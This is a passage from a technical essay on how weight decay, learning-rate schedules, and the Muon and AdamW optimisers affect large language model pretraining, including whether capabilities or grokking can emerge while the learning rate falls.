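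To test whether the larger steps cause the improvement, Arefin and colleagues recorded the relative step sizes of two 162-million-parameter runs, one with early decay and one without. They then trained new models with the weight norm fixed and imposed the recorded step sizes. The steps from the run with early decay gave a final loss 0.022 nats lower than the steps from the other run, compared with a difference of 0.017 nats between the original runs. About four-fifths of this gain came from steps taken after decay had ended.

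Liu and colleagues improved on a run with λ = 0.3 by letting the weight norm grow faster late in training, which lowered the effective learning rate sooner. So a small norm is not a goal in itself. The critical norm proposed for grokking has no clear counterpart in these results.

### Lowering the learning rate to zero

Most large training runs decay the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak. Bergsma and colleagues compared this with linear decay to zero in hundreds of AdamW runs, using models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the peak learning rate was tuned for each schedule, linear decay to zero gave the lowest loss for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. Its advantage grew with more data. A model with 610 million parameters reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200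 with decay to a tenth of the peak.

Bergsma and colleagues explain this in similar terms to Liu and colleagues. A high learning rate moves the weights away from their random starting point, and a low one averages out the noise in the gradients. With more data, the model spends more of the run limited by noise, so a low final rate helps more. Linear decay to zero did slightly better than cosine decay to zero. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that the cosine schedule gets close to zero too early, so the last updates contribute too little.

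V4-Flash was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter. If the trend that Bergsma and colleagues found continued to that ratio, reducing the learning rate only tenfold would miss some improvement. However, they tested neither Muon nor models of this size.

A schedule with a long constant stage also changes the learning rate early in training. *IMU-1* (2026) sets the constant rate at 55% of the peak it uses for a cosine schedule. The learning rates of the two schedules add up to nearly the same total over the whole run, because a cosine curve averages about half its peak. Just after warmup, however, the learning rate is almost twice as high with the cosine schedule. If a mechanism forms once the summed learning rate reaches a fixed value, it would take up to 1.8 times as many steps to form with the constant schedule.

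### Could a capability jump while the learning rate falls?

A benchmark score could rise sharply in this stage even if no mechanism forms. Suppose the logit of the correct token leads its rivals by 1 on average, and noise in the weights adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the correct token 84% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to 98%. If a problem requires ten correct tokens in a row and the errors are independent, the same reduction raises the model's success rate from 18% to 79%.

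Published runs can't easily show whether this happens, because developers change other settings at the same time. *Xmodel-2.5* (2025), a model with 1.3 billion parameters, switched to a data blend with 67% instruction-style data when its learning rate began to fall. DeepSeek extended the length of its training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million during the V4 runs, and changed the weight of an auxiliary loss when the learning rate began to fall. A sudden improvement in such a run might come from any of these changes.

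A fair test would train two copies of the model on the same data from just before the start of decay, lowering the learning rate in only one. Measuring attention patterns and removing heads at several points during training would show whether a new mechanism had formed or an existing one had become more reliable. The experiments by Liu, Bergsma, Arefin and their colleagues vary the relevant settings but measure the loss, so they don't answer this question.

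### Muon early and late in training

Muon moves quickly at first but can overshoot near a good solution, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* derives this for a simplified problem, recovering a matrix from linear measurements. In this problem, gradient descent removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error at each step, while Muon removes a fixed amount.

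With η = 0.01 and the other constants in the paper's bounds set to 1, gradient descent takes about 230 steps to reduce an error from 1 to 0.01, and Muon takes about 50. Gradient descent needs another 115 steps to reach 0.001, but Muon cannot reach it at this learning rate because each of its steps changes the error by about 0.02. The largest safe step for Muon shrinks in proportion to the remaining error, so η has to fall as training proceeds.

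The paper also tests the idea on language models. A small model trained on Shakespeare improved quickly with Muon for the first 500 steps, but at a constant learning rate the loss then levelled off at a fairly high value. Lowering the learning rate removed this plateau but slowed the early progress.

A larger test trained a 250-million-parameter model on web text, using Muon at a constant learning rate before switching to AdamW. In 15,000-step runs, later switches between steps 10,000 and 14,000 generally gave a lower final loss. In 20,000-step runs, switching at step 16,000, 18,000 or 19,000 gave a lower final loss than using Muon throughout with a falling learning rate. These results support a late switch at this scale, but the experiment appears to have used a single seed. AdamW may also have made smaller updates, which could explain part of the gain.

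*Xmodel-2.5* reports a gain from the opposite switch. Its developers trained the model with AdamW for 530,000 steps, then used Muon for the 20,000 steps in which the learning rate fell. The average score on 13 reasoning tasks was 4.58 percentage points higher than with AdamW throughout.

The two findings may be compatible. In Xmodel-2.5, η fell exponentially while Muon was in use, which limits overshooting. The data also changed at the same moment, so fast early progress may have been useful again. The developers used the same η in both versions and attribute the whole gain to Muon. But the same η can produce very different step sizes with the two optimisers, so a better-tuned AdamW might have achieved part of that gain.

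DeepSeek and Moonshot kept using Muon as the learning rate fell, rather than switching to AdamW. Reducing the learning rate tenfold also makes the jumps around a solution about ten times smaller. DeepSeek encountered loss spikes in V4, which it links to extreme values in the layers that divide tokens among experts. It suppressed the spikes by limiting those values and by temporarily using slightly older weights to choose the experts. Neither *Kimi K2* nor *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports loss spikes. Muon can therefore train very large models stably with these precautions, but none of these runs has a matched AdamW run of the same size for comparison.

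### Grokking and mechanisms in large models

When a model trains on its corpus in a single pass, its loss on each batch is computed before it has trained on that batch, so the loss measures performance on new text. A grokking delay therefore can't occur for the corpus as a whole.

Delayed generalisation could still occur for parts of the corpus, because web text repeats some passages, standard exercises and facts many times. A model might memorise the answers to common sums early and learn a general method for addition much later. Learning that method would barely change the overall loss, because such sums make up a tiny share of the text.

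To detect this, an experimenter would need to know which examples the model had seen and when it memorised them. The experimenter would also need new examples of the same kind and difficulty, because a delay on harder examples might reflect their difficulty rather than grokking. A rise in benchmark scores after the average training loss has levelled off is not enough evidence, because the model may still be learning rare material that has little effect on the average.

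Even if such local grokking occurs, weight decay may not control its timing as it does in modular addition. The gradient from the rest of the corpus never vanishes, so the weights keep changing for reasons unrelated to the memorised examples. The nine decay timescales in V4.1-Flash are enough for weight decay to matter, but they can't be used to predict a delay.

There is little direct evidence about the mechanisms that Muon produces in large models. Their developers evaluate the finished models mainly with benchmarks, which don't show when a mechanism formed. The closest comparisons come from much smaller models. Ruan and colleagues compared the features of language models with up to 354 million parameters, but trained them without weight decay and used only one seed for the largest. Arefin and colleagues studied models with up to billions of parameters, but tracked weight norms and step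 sizes, not attention heads.

Anyone can test the released weights of a model such as DeepSeek-V4 for induction heads, but finding out whether Muon changed when they formed would require matched runs like those proposed in the previous section. For a model like V4.1-Flash, training to step 11,000 would take about 2.5% of the full run.
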